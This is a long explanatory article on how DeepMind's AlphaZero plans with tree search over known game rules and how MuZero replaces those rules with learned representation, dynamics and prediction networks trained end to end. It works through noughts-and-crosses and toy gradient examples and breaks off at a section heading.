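# From AlphaZero to MuZero: planning with a model trained end to end, and how far the design scales

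## AlphaZero: tree search with known rules and a learned network

AlphaZero is a computer program that taught itself to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. The AI company DeepMind published it in December 2017 and two years later published MuZero, which plays the same three games and 57 Atari video games. Both programs look ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, evaluating the situations at the ends of its branches, and using the results to choose an action. AlphaZero computes the continuations with the exact rules of the game, which programmers wrote into it, whereas MuZero predicts them with a neural network that it trains from experience. The rest of MuZero, including the search and the training loop, is mostly the same as in AlphaZero, with some adjustments.

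### Agents, rewards, policies and values

Both programs belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and seeing how well it did. The program is the *agent*. At each step it observes a situation and picks an *action*; the environment then moves to a new situation and returns a *reward*, which is just a number. A game of noughts and crosses is enough to fix the ideas. Here X is to move:

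```
X  X  .
O  O  .
.  O  X
```

The agent plays X and has three actions. The top-right square completes a row and wins. The middle-right square blocks O's row, but O can still draw by taking the top-right square. The bottom-left square lets O complete the middle row and win. Moves that leave the game unfinished earn a reward of 0. The last move earns +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

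A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given situation. Someone who picks at random among three squares has a policy of one third for each. The *value* of a situation is the expected sum of future rewards from there. Later rewards are usually discounted, so they count for less. In a board game the only reward comes at the end, so the value is the expected result.

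The value of a position depends on the policies both players follow. If both move at random, X's move to the middle-right square leads to a win half the time and a draw half the time, so its value is 0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for the bottom-left square and 1 for the top-right, and the value of the position is the average of the three, 1/3. If X instead chooses the top-right square with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, while O still moves at random, the value of the position rises to 0.8.

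A *model* predicts which situation follows an action and what reward comes with it. A few lines of code are enough to model noughts and crosses. The game is also small enough to list every way it might end (there are five from the position above) and choose the best move. Chess and Go have far too many continuations for that, so a program has to estimate values and policies for positions it has never encountered.

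AlphaZero makes those estimates with a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A board goes in, coded as numbers, and other numbers come out. Training needs a *loss*, a single figure for how far the output lies from the output one wanted. Calculus gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and *gradient descent* moves every parameter a small step the other way:

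θ ← θ − α · ∂(loss)/∂θ

Here θ stands for the parameters and α for the size of the step. Over very many examples the outputs drift towards their targets.

### Looking ahead by sampling

Game programs have long combined a function that looks ahead with a function that scores the positions it reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Such programs search by minimax, passing scores back up to the current position on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. Alpha-beta pruning refines minimax by skipping branches that provably cannot change the result. Experts tuned the scoring function by hand.

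Go defeated this approach. What worked better was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006 and which, as Plaat recalls, upset researchers brought up on minimax, because it samples and deliberately leaves some moves unexamined. MCTS grows its tree one path at a time:

1. Select. Starting at the current position, the root, walk down the tree, at each node taking a move that has done well so far or that the search has seldom tried.
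2. Expand. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it as a new node.
3. Evaluate. Estimate the value of that new position.
4. Back up. Carry the estimate back along the path, adding one to the visit count of each move on it and folding the estimate into that move's average.

One such pass is a *simulation*, and the number of simulations before each real move is the *search budget*.

Older programs were weak at the third step. They evaluated a new position with a playout (or rollout), a fast and partly random game from there to the end. *Simulation-based search* (Silver and Barreto, 2022) describes the standard form, in which every simulation has a first stage inside the tree and a second stage of pure playout. In the position above, a random playout after the middle-right square is equally likely to end in a win or a draw. Many playouts average out at 0.5, which is wrong against any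 opponent who sees the block. Go programs of this kind reached strong amateur level, but only with playout policies that contained a good deal of handcrafted Go knowledge.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, added two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. It still used playouts, and its training started from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a later version that has a single network, learns only from games against itself and uses no playouts. AlphaZero has the same design without the Go-specific parts.

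### What the network contributes to the search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as (**p**, v) = f(s), where s is a board position, **p** is a list of move probabilities called the *policy prior*, and v is an estimate of the final result. The prior steers the selection step towards plausible moves, and the value estimate replaces the playout.

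Suppose a half-trained network assigns prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the top-right, middle-right and bottom-left squares in the noughts-and-crosses position. The first simulation follows the largest prior to the middle right, where the network estimates the new position's value to X as 0.2. The second tries the bottom left and gets −0.3. The third tries the top right, which ends the game, so the value is an exact +1 from the rules rather than a network estimate. A later simulation returns to the middle right, goes one move deeper to O's reply in the corner, and gets a value of 0, which lowers the average for the middle right from 0.2 to 0.1. Most simulations then choose the winning move. After a hundred simulations, the visit counts might be 90 for the top right, 7 for the middle right and 3 for the bottom left.

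These counts, rather than the averages, give the *search policy* π. Its general form is

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

where N(a) is the number of visits to move a at the root and the "temperature" τ sets how sharply the policy favours the leader. With τ = 1 the search policy in the example is 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. With τ = 0.5 the first figure climbs to 0.99. The network's favourite was a drawing move, and the search has overruled it.

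Earlier chess programs built on MCTS had been much weaker than those built on alpha-beta. Silver and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's success with MCTS to the way it averages evaluations. A neural network makes occasional large errors, and minimax passes the largest of them up to the root, while averaging over a whole subtree tends to cancel them. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact and is not an experimental result.

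### The learning loop

AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays both sides of every game. Before each move in training it runs 800 simulations, then draws its move from the search policy. Random noise on the prior at the root helps to keep the games varied. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the search policy π and the result z. The loss is

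l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last discourages large parameters. In the example, suppose the network had put the position's value at 0.1 and X went on to win. The first term is then 0.81 and the second 1.53. If training moves the value to 0.5 and the prior to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the two terms fall to 0.25 and 0.61. The new parameters are used immediately in the next games, where a better prior and more accurate values improve the search.

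In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to beat the current best network in 55% of their games before it could generate training data. AlphaZero dropped this test and updates a single network continually. It also stopped rotating and reflecting positions, which is valid in Go but not in chess, because pawns only move forward. To account for draws, it predicts the expected result rather than the probability of winning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) still describes AlphaZero with the same visit-count policy and the same two targets.

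### Why this is policy iteration

Policy iteration is a classic method for finding the best policy when one has a model. It alternates between policy evaluation, which computes the values that follow from the current policy, and policy improvement, which uses those values to choose better actions. On the small board, evaluating random play gives the three squares the values 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and improvement then shifts all the probability to the first square. If O's replies are improved too, the next evaluation gives the true values of 1, 0 and −1. Silver and Barreto note that policy iteration reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of rounds when the problem has finitely many situations and actions.

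AlphaZero approximates both steps of policy iteration. Search is the improvement step, since it turns the network's policy prior into a stronger search policy. Self-play is the evaluation step. The players choose their moves with the search policy, so the results of their games are samples of that policy's value, not the raw network's. The network is then trained on both the search policy and the game results, and the process iterates because later searches use the updated network. Silver and colleagues contrast AlphaGo Zero with a 2014 project by Guo and colleagues, which trained a network for Atari games on the output of a tree search. That search never used the trained network, so it did not improve as the network learned.

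The guarantee for the exact method does not apply to AlphaZero. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves the policy as long as the value estimates inside it are accurate enough. A network with random parameters plainly does not produce such estimates in most positions. Learning presumably starts from the end of the game, where the rules supply exact results, so the network first learns to judge positions a move or two from the finish and then those a little earlier.

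Search can make the network play much better. Silver and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The same network without search, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. So after 40 days of training, the network had still learned only part of what the search could find.

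### Two separate components

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, describes AlphaZero's planning as using two separate components: a simulator that applies the rules and a network that assesses the positions the simulator produces. The network takes in a position and returns move probabilities and a value. It does not take in a move or predict the position that the move leads to. In the sense of "model" used here, AlphaZero's model is therefore the simulator, which was not trained, although people sometimes describe AlphaZero as having learned a model of chess.

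The search draws on the rules in three places:

- State transitions. Whenever a simulation follows a new move, the simulator computes the resulting position exactly, however deep in the tree it lies.
- Legal actions. The chess network spreads its probabilities over 4,672 conceivable moves, nearly all of them illegal in any given position. At every node the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest.
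- The end of the game. The simulator recognises checkmate or a draw, stops the simulation there and supplies the true result in place of the network's estimate.

AlphaZero also used the rules outside the search, to score self-play games and to shape the network's input, which for chess includes castling rights, repetitions of the position and the number of moves without progress. DeepMind's claim that AlphaZero had no domain knowledge beyond the rules is accurate, but the system relied heavily on those rules.

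### Results in 2017 and 2018

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, with the same architecture and almost the same settings. For the 2017 paper, 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips (TPUs) generated the training games while 64 second-generation ones trained the network, which gives some idea of how much computation search requires. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. The trained copies played against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs in chess and shogi, and an AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

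| Game and opponent | 2017, 100 games each | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% of games |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% of games |

Stockfish's developers thought the first chess match had hurt their program by fixing its time at one minute a move and giving it little memory for storing positions. In the final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (December 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave each side three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and ran Stockfish on the number of processor cores used in the computer chess world championship. AlphaZero took 57% of the points, a clear win but a narrower one than the 2017 headlines had suggested. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's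 thinking time. The hardware remained hard to compare, since AlphaZero ran on TPUs that Stockfish could not use. But AlphaZero's search was clearly much more selective, examining about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million.

### Where exact rules run out

All three uses of the rules require that somebody can write them down and run them thousands of times before every move. An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen receives only images and a score. It has no function that takes an image and a joystick movement and returns the next image, and a single image may not determine what happens next, because a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. The emulator contains the game's rules, and a program allowed to copy and rewind it could use it to search, but an agent that has only the screen cannot. AlphaZero's design also assumed two players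 and a single reward at the end, whereas Atari games have one player and award points throughout.

Before MuZero, methods that plan with a model held the records in chess and Go, while the best results on Atari came from model-free methods, which learn a policy or a value directly from experience without predicting what their actions will lead to. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that model-free methods were far behind in games that demand precise lookahead. They give robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as examples of practical fields where AlphaZero's kind of planning could not be applied directly. An engineer can often build a simulator of a robot arm, but the search will then find plans that work in the simulator, and these may fail wherever friction or a loose cable makes the real arm behave differently. For an assistant that deals with people, an engineer could write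 down hardly any rules. MuZero keeps the tree search and replaces the rules with a learned network in all three places where AlphaZero's search uses them, except that it still checks for legal moves at the root.

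## MuZero's three learned functions

The network that takes over from the rules in MuZero has three parts, which Schrittwieser and colleagues define as follows:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(**p**ᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The *representation function* h takes the observations up to the present time t and returns a *hidden state* s⁰, a stack of number grids that represents the current situation. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action and returns the predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior **p** and a value v. The superscript k counts steps simulated in the model from time t, so s³ represents the situation three actions ahead, before the agent has taken any of them in the real game.

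Only h receives observations. It produces the hidden state s⁰, and g then computes s¹ = g(s⁰, a¹), s² = g(s¹, a²) and so on, which is called *unrolling* the model. The function f does the same job as AlphaZero's whole network, but takes a hidden state as input instead of a board. Before each real action, h runs once, while g and f run again for each new node in the search tree.

The input to h depends on the problem. DeepMind's experiments used board positions and screen images. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a program that manages a communications network of drones, where the observations might include the drones' positions, lost data packets and battery levels.

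### One move in Go

In Go, the input to the representation function h is a stack of 17 planes, each a 19×19 grid. For each of the last eight positions, one plane marks the stones of the player to move and another marks the opponent's. The final plane gives the colour to move. The planes pass through 16 residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input. Each layer computes every number from a 3×3 neighbourhood in all the planes of the previous layer. The resulting hidden state has 256 planes of 19×19, or 92,416 numbers. That is about 15 times as many as the input has, so the hidden state in Go is not a compressed summary of the board.

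A few further layers in f use s⁰ to compute a value and 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for passing. To try the corner, MuZero encodes the action as a plane with a one at the chosen point and zeros elsewhere, and appends it to the 256 planes of s⁰. (A pass is a plane of zeros.) The dynamics function g, which also has 16 residual blocks, turns this stack into s¹, and f(s¹) gives White's likely replies and a new value. The search has no board, so if Black's stone captures something, the capture only has to show up in the policies and values that f computes from s¹ onwards. MuZero doesn't use the reward output of g here because Go gives no reward before the end.

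The encoding varies by game. MuZero encodes a chess move in eight planes, which mark the square the piece leaves, the square it reaches, whether that square is on the board, and which piece a pawn promotes to, if any. The chess input also covers the last 100 positions, compared with eight in AlphaZero, so that the network can predict draws. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and AlphaZero had a counter for this.

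After each run of h or g, MuZero rescales the hidden state so that its smallest number becomes 0 and its largest 1:

s_scaled = (s − min(s)) / (max(s) − min(s))

A hidden state of (−2, 0, 1, 2), for instance, becomes (0, 0.5, 0.75, 1). This scaling puts the state in the same range as the action planes and stops its values from growing as g runs repeatedly.

AlphaZero's network had 20 residual blocks and evaluated every position from scratch. MuZero uses less computation per node but was slightly stronger at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden states retain the results of earlier computation, so each application of the dynamics function g builds on the analysis of earlier positions. They did not test this explanation.

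### One stack of Atari frames

For an Atari game, h receives the last 32 screen images at 96×96 pixels and the 32 actions that led to them. The actions are included because pressing a button does not always change the picture. Each image supplies three planes, for red, green and blue. Each action supplies one plane filled with the action's index divided by 18, the number of possible joystick actions on the console. The input has 128 planes in total, or 1,179,648 numbers.

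The first layers of h shrink the grid. A convolution that moves two pixels at a time halves it to 48×48, and a second halves it to 24×24. Averaging neighbouring cells then reduces it to 12×12 and finally to 6×6, with residual blocks in between. The hidden state has 256 planes of 6×6, or 9,216 numbers, 128 times fewer than the input. Each cell covers 16×16 pixels of the screen. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the ball is much smaller than a cell, so the network has to encode the ball's exact position in the values of the 256 planes.

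To predict what happens if the paddle moves left, MuZero adds planes that encode "left" to the hidden state and runs g, which returns the next 6×6 stack and the expected reward for that step. Then f gives 18 action probabilities and a value. Because scores differ enormously between games, the network expresses rewards and values as probabilities over 601 levels on a compressed scale, and MuZero converts the average level back into points. MuZero never turns the hidden state back into an image. Working at 6×6 means g needs much less computation than h, which matters because a search in Atari runs 50 simulations.

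### How the model replaces the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to determine the next position, the legal moves and when the game ended. MuZero handles each of these differently.

**State transitions.** Each node of MuZero's tree holds a hidden state, and g computes each child's hidden state from its parent's. Because g is learned and not exact, s¹ can contain an error, which then passes into s² and everything below it.

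**Legal actions.** At the root, MuZero can query the environment for the legal actions and set the probabilities of all others to zero. Deeper in the tree it doesn't check legality, so the search could place a stone on an occupied point. Training makes this rare because the policy targets come from searches in real positions, where illegal moves have zero probability, and f soon learns to give them almost none. If a simulation did try an illegal move, the result would be arbitrary, because g was never trained on one.

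When AlphaZero's search reaches a winning move at noughts and crosses, the rules give it an exact value of +1. MuZero's search would instead use the estimate from f, perhaps 0.96, and later simulations might continue past that move, with O replying after X has already won. To make this harmless, training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the predicted value should stay the same whatever moves follow. The search still lacks the exact results that AlphaZero could rely on near the end of a game.

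MuZero searches without a game simulator, but DeepMind's description of it as mastering these games without their rules needs some qualification. In the real games, the environment still enforces the rules, lists the legal moves and reports the result. The programmers also put some knowledge into the encodings, such as the planes for pawn promotion.

### Why the hidden state need not match the screen

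Training adjusts the hidden states only so that the policies, values and rewards computed from them match their targets. It never compares a hidden state with the screen, the board or the console's memory. Two screens that differ only in a flickering background can therefore share a hidden state, because they call for the same actions and lead to the same score. In DeepMind's announcement of *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) give the example of rain, where knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops.

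Many earlier methods trained the model to predict what the agent would see next. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020), in *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, describe SimPLe, a 2019 method that predicts the frames of Atari games and uses the predicted video to help train a policy. MuZero scored higher than SimPLe in all 36 games for which SimPLe has a published score. But MuZero learned from 20 billion frames and SimPLe from about 400,000, so the result provides little evidence about whether predicting pixels is a good idea.

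Dreamer, another family of agents with learned models, is an intermediate design. It predicts future hidden states much as g does, but it also trains a decoder to rebuild the image from each one. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) argues that rebuilding the image ties the hidden states to what the agent observes and makes them easier to reuse for other tasks, though he regards it as optional. The drawback is that the network uses capacity on whatever fills the screen. If the loss averages the error over all pixels, a large moving background affects it far more than a small ball does.

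*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) compared the two approaches more directly by giving two agents the same kind of lookahead but different models. One model predicted only rewards, discounts and values, and the other predicted the next observation. The agents had 20 steps to collect as many goals as possible in a small maze. With no randomness in the maze, the value-predicting agent scored 9.29 and the observation-predicting agent 9.30, although the value-predicting agent usually learned faster. When the goals wandered at random and moves sometimes repeated themselves, the value-predicting agent scored 8.11. The observation-predicting agent scored 7.55, slightly less than a simple program that always heads for the nearest goal (7.58).

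Oh and colleagues' explanation is that a model that must output a single picture will output an average of the possible ones. If a goal may move left or right, half a goal appears in each place, and the value of that blurred picture is not the average of the values of the two real ones. A model trained on values can learn to predict the average value directly. This argument applies only to models that predict a single picture. SimPLe and Dreamer avoid the blur by sampling from several possible futures.

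### What the hidden state contains

Hidden states can end up resembling the true situation even though MuZero is not trained to reconstruct its observations. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Two numbers, position and speed, fully describe the car, and the hidden state had four. When they plotted the hidden states, the grid of positions and speeds was largely recognisable, though bent and stretched so that situations a few actions apart lay close together. They also noticed that rescaling the hidden state always makes one of its four numbers 0 and another 1, which leaves little freedom for the rest. This should hardly matter in a hidden state with thousands of numbers.

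In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to small versions of MuZero and examined the images it produced from the hidden state. In 9×9 Go, the decoder reproduced the stones accurately in familiar kinds of position, but in Breakout it left out the ball. The Breakout agent still averaged 359 points, compared with 383 for an agent without a decoder and about 30 for the human tester in the original MuZero paper. Scoring that high requires following the ball, so the hidden state probably contained its position in a form the decoder failed to recover. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues more generally that a test of how well a hidden state supports forecasts cannot also test how well it supports decisions.

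Training a hidden state on one scoring system may discard details that the agent would need under another. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving MuZero extra training objectives, such as rebuilding the image or predicting its own future hidden states. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, agents that had trained on 500 levels then did better on new ones, so training on rewards, values and policies alone had missed something useful. The extra objectives helped less when a simulated robot arm had to perform tasks it had not trained on, even though one might expect a richer hidden state to help most there, so keeping more detail is evidently not enough to prepare an agent for a new goal.

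A less obvious risk is that h and g may produce different hidden states for the same position. After ten moves in MountainCar, MuZero can obtain a hidden state either by applying h to the new observations or by unrolling g ten times from the start. De Vries and colleagues found that these methods led to quite different regions of the hidden space, since nothing in MuZero's loss requires the two states to match. The predictions can still be right in both regions, but f has to learn them separately for each. De Vries and colleagues also suspected that planning could become unstable.

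In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied linear systems with random noise, which are simple enough for proofs. The aim in these systems is to keep a cost low, and the cost depends on the square of the state. They proved that a method much like MuZero's can find a nearly optimal controller from limited data. They also found a related problem. Rotating the hidden state can leave the cost unchanged, so a model that learns by predicting costs one step ahead may rotate the state without penalty.

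A learned model can predict the next cost correctly and still get later costs wrong. Suppose the hidden state is a pair of numbers and the cost is the sum of their squares. At each step, the first number halves and the second drops to zero, so the state goes from (2, 0) to (1, 0) and then (0.5, 0), with costs of 1 and 0.25. Now suppose the learned model does the same but also rotates the result by a quarter turn. It goes from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and the cost of 1 is still correct. At the next step, the 1 drops to zero instead of halving because it is now the second number, and the predicted cost is 0 instead of 0.25. Tian and colleagues recommend training on predictions several steps ahead or realigning the coordinates. MuZero does the former by unrolling its model for five steps in training.

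### The Predictron and Value Prediction Networks

MuZero was not the first system to train a model on values alone. Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, treated the model as the hidden layers of a single deep network. The Predictron encodes its input as an abstract state and then applies the same small block of layers up to 16 times. Each application produces a new state, a reward r and a discount γ, and a further network estimates the value v of each state. For three steps these combine into one estimate of the total reward to come:

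G = r₁ + γ₁(r₂ + γ₂(r₃ + γ₃v₃))

Training adjusts all the parts together so that G matches what actually happened. The internal steps don't have to correspond to steps of real time. For example, a single internal step might jump to the far end of a corridor.

In one experiment, the Predictron received five video frames of a simulated pool table and forecast events such as collisions and balls falling into pockets. Silver and colleagues used its forecasts to choose among 256 possible shots and potted 27 balls in 50 attempts, compared with 10 using an ordinary network of the same depth. In a separate comparison, the Predictron predicted more accurately than an ordinary network with about four times as many parameters, so its structure mattered more than its size. But its model takes no actions as input, so it can estimate how well things will go but not what would happen if the agent did something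 else.

Value Prediction Networks, the value-predicting agents from the maze experiment, added actions to the learned model. Their encoder corresponds to h, two modules together correspond to g, and a value module corresponds to the value half of f. Each step of the model represents a real action or a short routine, such as walking to the next junction. To plan, the agent follows the four most promising options at each of the first three steps and only the best one after that, then averages the value estimates from the different depths. Looking three steps (about half a second) ahead, it outscored DQN, a well-known model-free method, in seven of nine Atari games, including Seaquest, where it scored 5,628 to DQN's 2,951.

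MuZero added a policy to the predictions of a Value Prediction Network and replaced its short lookahead with AlphaZero's tree search. These two changes depend on each other. A Value Prediction Network ranks its options by running the model once for each, which is practical with four directions in a maze but would take 362 runs at every node in Go. A policy prior ranks all the moves in one run of f, so the search can go deep on a few of them. The search then returns an improved policy for f to learn from, while the older lookahead supplied only better values. Schrittwieser and colleagues name Value Prediction Networks as perhaps the closest precursor. Plaat and colleagues describe MuZero as the Predictron joined with self-play, but that description leaves out the actions, which MuZero's model takes as input.

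## Training the three functions together by backpropagation

MuZero trains h, g and f on records of its own play. At every step it stores the observation, the action it took, the reward that followed, and the policy π and value estimate ν produced by its search. A buffer holds the most recent records, which for board games are the last million games. Atari games can last half an hour and their images take up more memory, so for Atari the buffer holds the latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves.

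Playing and training happen at the same time. The training program runs for a million steps, each on a batch of 2,048 positions (1,024 in Atari), and sends an updated network to the game-playing programs every 1,000 steps.

### One training step

For each training example in the batch, MuZero samples a time step t from a stored game. The representation function h encodes the observations up to t as s⁰. MuZero then unrolls g for K = 5 steps, using the actions the agent took next in that game, and f computes a policy and a value from each of the six hidden states.

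| Step | Hidden state | Predictions | Targets from the stored game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) | **p**⁰, v⁰ | πₜ, zₜ |
| 1 | s¹ = g(s⁰, aₜ₊₁) | r¹, **p**¹, v¹ | uₜ₊₁, πₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁ |
| 2 | s² = g(s¹, aₜ₊₂) | r², **p**², v² | uₜ₊₂, πₜ₊₂, zₜ₊₂ |
| … | … | … | … |
| 5 | s⁵ = g(s⁴, aₜ₊₅) | r⁵, **p**⁵, v⁵ | uₜ₊₅, πₜ₊₅, zₜ₊₅ |

Here u is the reward the agent actually received, and z is a value target that MuZero computes from later rewards. The network receives no observation after time t, but later observations affect the training targets, because the search that produced πₜ₊₃ started from the screen at time t+3. The network therefore has to predict, from the third unrolled state, the same choice of action as a search that was given three more screens.

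The unroll follows the actions the agent took because only those have recorded consequences. For other actions, g generalises from similar moments elsewhere in the data.

Sometimes a game ends within the five steps. In the pseudocode DeepMind released with the MuZero paper, reposted by ipsec as *MuZero pseudocode*, any state past the end has a value target of 0 and no policy target. *MooZi* (Wang, 2022), an open-source reimplementation of MuZero, instead adds a dummy action that the policy learns to choose whenever the game is over. This discourages the search from using simulations on moves that could never happen.

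In board games, MuZero samples stored positions uniformly for its training batches. In Atari, it samples positions more often when the search value ν and the target z were far apart. It then divides each position's loss by how over-represented that position is, so one sampled ten times as often as average counts a tenth as much each time. The average gradient stays the same as under uniform sampling, but positions with a large gap between ν and z appear in more batches.

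### The loss

For one sampled position the loss is

lₜ(θ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, **p**ᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ)] + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the parameters of all three functions.

The policy term lᵖ and the penalty on large parameters are the same as in AlphaZero. The value term lᵛ is also the same in board games, where it is the squared error (z − v)². In Atari, it is a cross-entropy over the 601 levels the network uses to represent values. The reward term lʳ has the same form as lᵛ in Atari, and MuZero omits it in board games. The sum of the reward terms starts at k = 1 because h does not predict a reward.

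If K were 0, the board-game loss would be identical to AlphaZero's. MuZero learns about the consequences of actions only from the terms with k ≥ 1.

No term in the loss compares s¹ with the hidden state that h would compute from the next observation, so the two can diverge. Wang added such a term to MooZi. It passes s¹ through another small network and measures the angle between the output and h's state for the next observation. Gradients flow only through s¹, on the reasoning that h's state, which comes later, has more information.

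### How one error corrects all three functions

Suppose each function just multiplies its input by a single number: 0.5 for h, 2 for g and 3 for f. An observation of o = 1 gives

s⁰ = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

s¹ = 2 × 0.5 = 1

v¹ = 3 × 1 = 3

If the value target is 2, the squared error is (3 − 2)² = 1. Backpropagation asks how that error would change if each number changed slightly, and it works from the output back to the input:

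1. The gradient of the squared error at v¹ is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2.
2. The function f multiplied s¹ = 1, so the gradient for f is 2 × 1 = 2. The gradient passed back to s¹ is 2 × 3 = 6.
3. The function g multiplied s⁰ = 0.5, so its gradient is 6 × 0.5 = 3. The gradient passed back to s⁰ is 6 × 2 = 12.
4. The function h multiplied o = 1, so its gradient is 12 × 1 = 12.

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 then lowers h from 0.5 to 0.38, g from 2 to 1.97 and f from 3 to 2.98. The same observation now gives a value of about 2.23, which is closer to the target. The representation function changed the most because the other two amplify its output. In a system that trained its model separately to predict the next screen, this error would have changed only f, and h and g would have kept producing states that led to wrong predictions from f.

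With more than one step, g appears more than once in the chain. Two steps turn s⁰ = 0.5 into s² = 2 and a value of 6. If the target is 5, the gradient for g is 6 from its first use and 6 from its second, and gradient descent uses their sum, 12. This is *backpropagation through time*, the standard way to train a recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself. Wang treats g as a recurrent network.

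The targets π, z and u are constants in the loss, so no gradient flows back through the search that produced π and z. "End-to-end" training therefore covers the chain from observations through h, g and f to the predictions.

### Two scalings

Gradients in recurrent networks can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of steps, as the toy example shows. The same error of 1 sends a gradient of 12 back to s⁰ after one step, 24 after two and 192 after five, because g doubles it each time. If g multiplied by 0.5 instead, the gradient would halve at each step. Another problem is that earlier states receive gradients from more steps. The state s¹ affects its own predictions and everything computed from it later, so it receives gradients from five steps, while s⁵ receives them from one.

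Schrittwieser and colleagues counter this with two scalings. The first multiplies the losses by 1/K, so that their total does not increase with a longer unroll. The second halves the gradient at the start of g. In the one-step example, the gradient of 12 passed back to h becomes 6, while those for g and f stay at 3 and 2. Over several steps the halvings accumulate. If each step's predictions contribute one unit of gradient, and g otherwise passes gradients back unchanged, s¹ receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.9 units, instead of 5, and the total stays below 2 for an unroll of any length.

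To halve a gradient without changing the prediction, the pseudocode replaces a hidden state s with 0.5s + 0.5s and treats the second term as a constant during backpropagation. The sum is still s, but the gradient flows back through only the first term.

The pseudocode differs from the paper in two details. It applies the factor 1/K only to the unrolled predictions and leaves those from s⁰ at full weight. It also halves the gradient between successive calls to g, but not between the first call and h, so in the one-step example h would keep its gradient of 12. Again assuming that g passes gradients back unchanged, a prediction five steps ahead reaches h with 1/5 × 1/16 = 1/80 of the weight of a prediction about the present. The representation function therefore learns mainly from predictions about the present, while predictions about the future mostly train the dynamics function. Wang uses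 a third variant, which applies the factor 1/K to policy and value losses but not to reward losses, and also caps the size of the gradient. Wang complained that the published pseudocode was not enough to reproduce the full algorithm.

### Value targets

In a board game the value target z is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game may go on for thousands of steps, and its total score depends on a great deal that has nothing to do with the present moment. MuZero therefore adds up the real rewards for the next n steps and uses the stored search value for the rest:

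zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

Here γ is the discount. Suppose n = 3, the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, the discount is 0.9, and the search three steps later estimated the value at 10. Then

z = 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 9.91

Using one estimate to train another is called *bootstrapping*. A small n makes the target depend heavily on ν, which is mostly wrong early in training, while a large n includes more real rewards, but these also reflect luck and any poor moves the agent made. DeepMind used n = 10 and a discount of 0.997 for the main Atari results. The agent chooses a new action every four frames, so ten steps last two-thirds of a second. At this discount, a reward loses half its weight after about 15 seconds of play.

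### Fitting large and small scores on one scale

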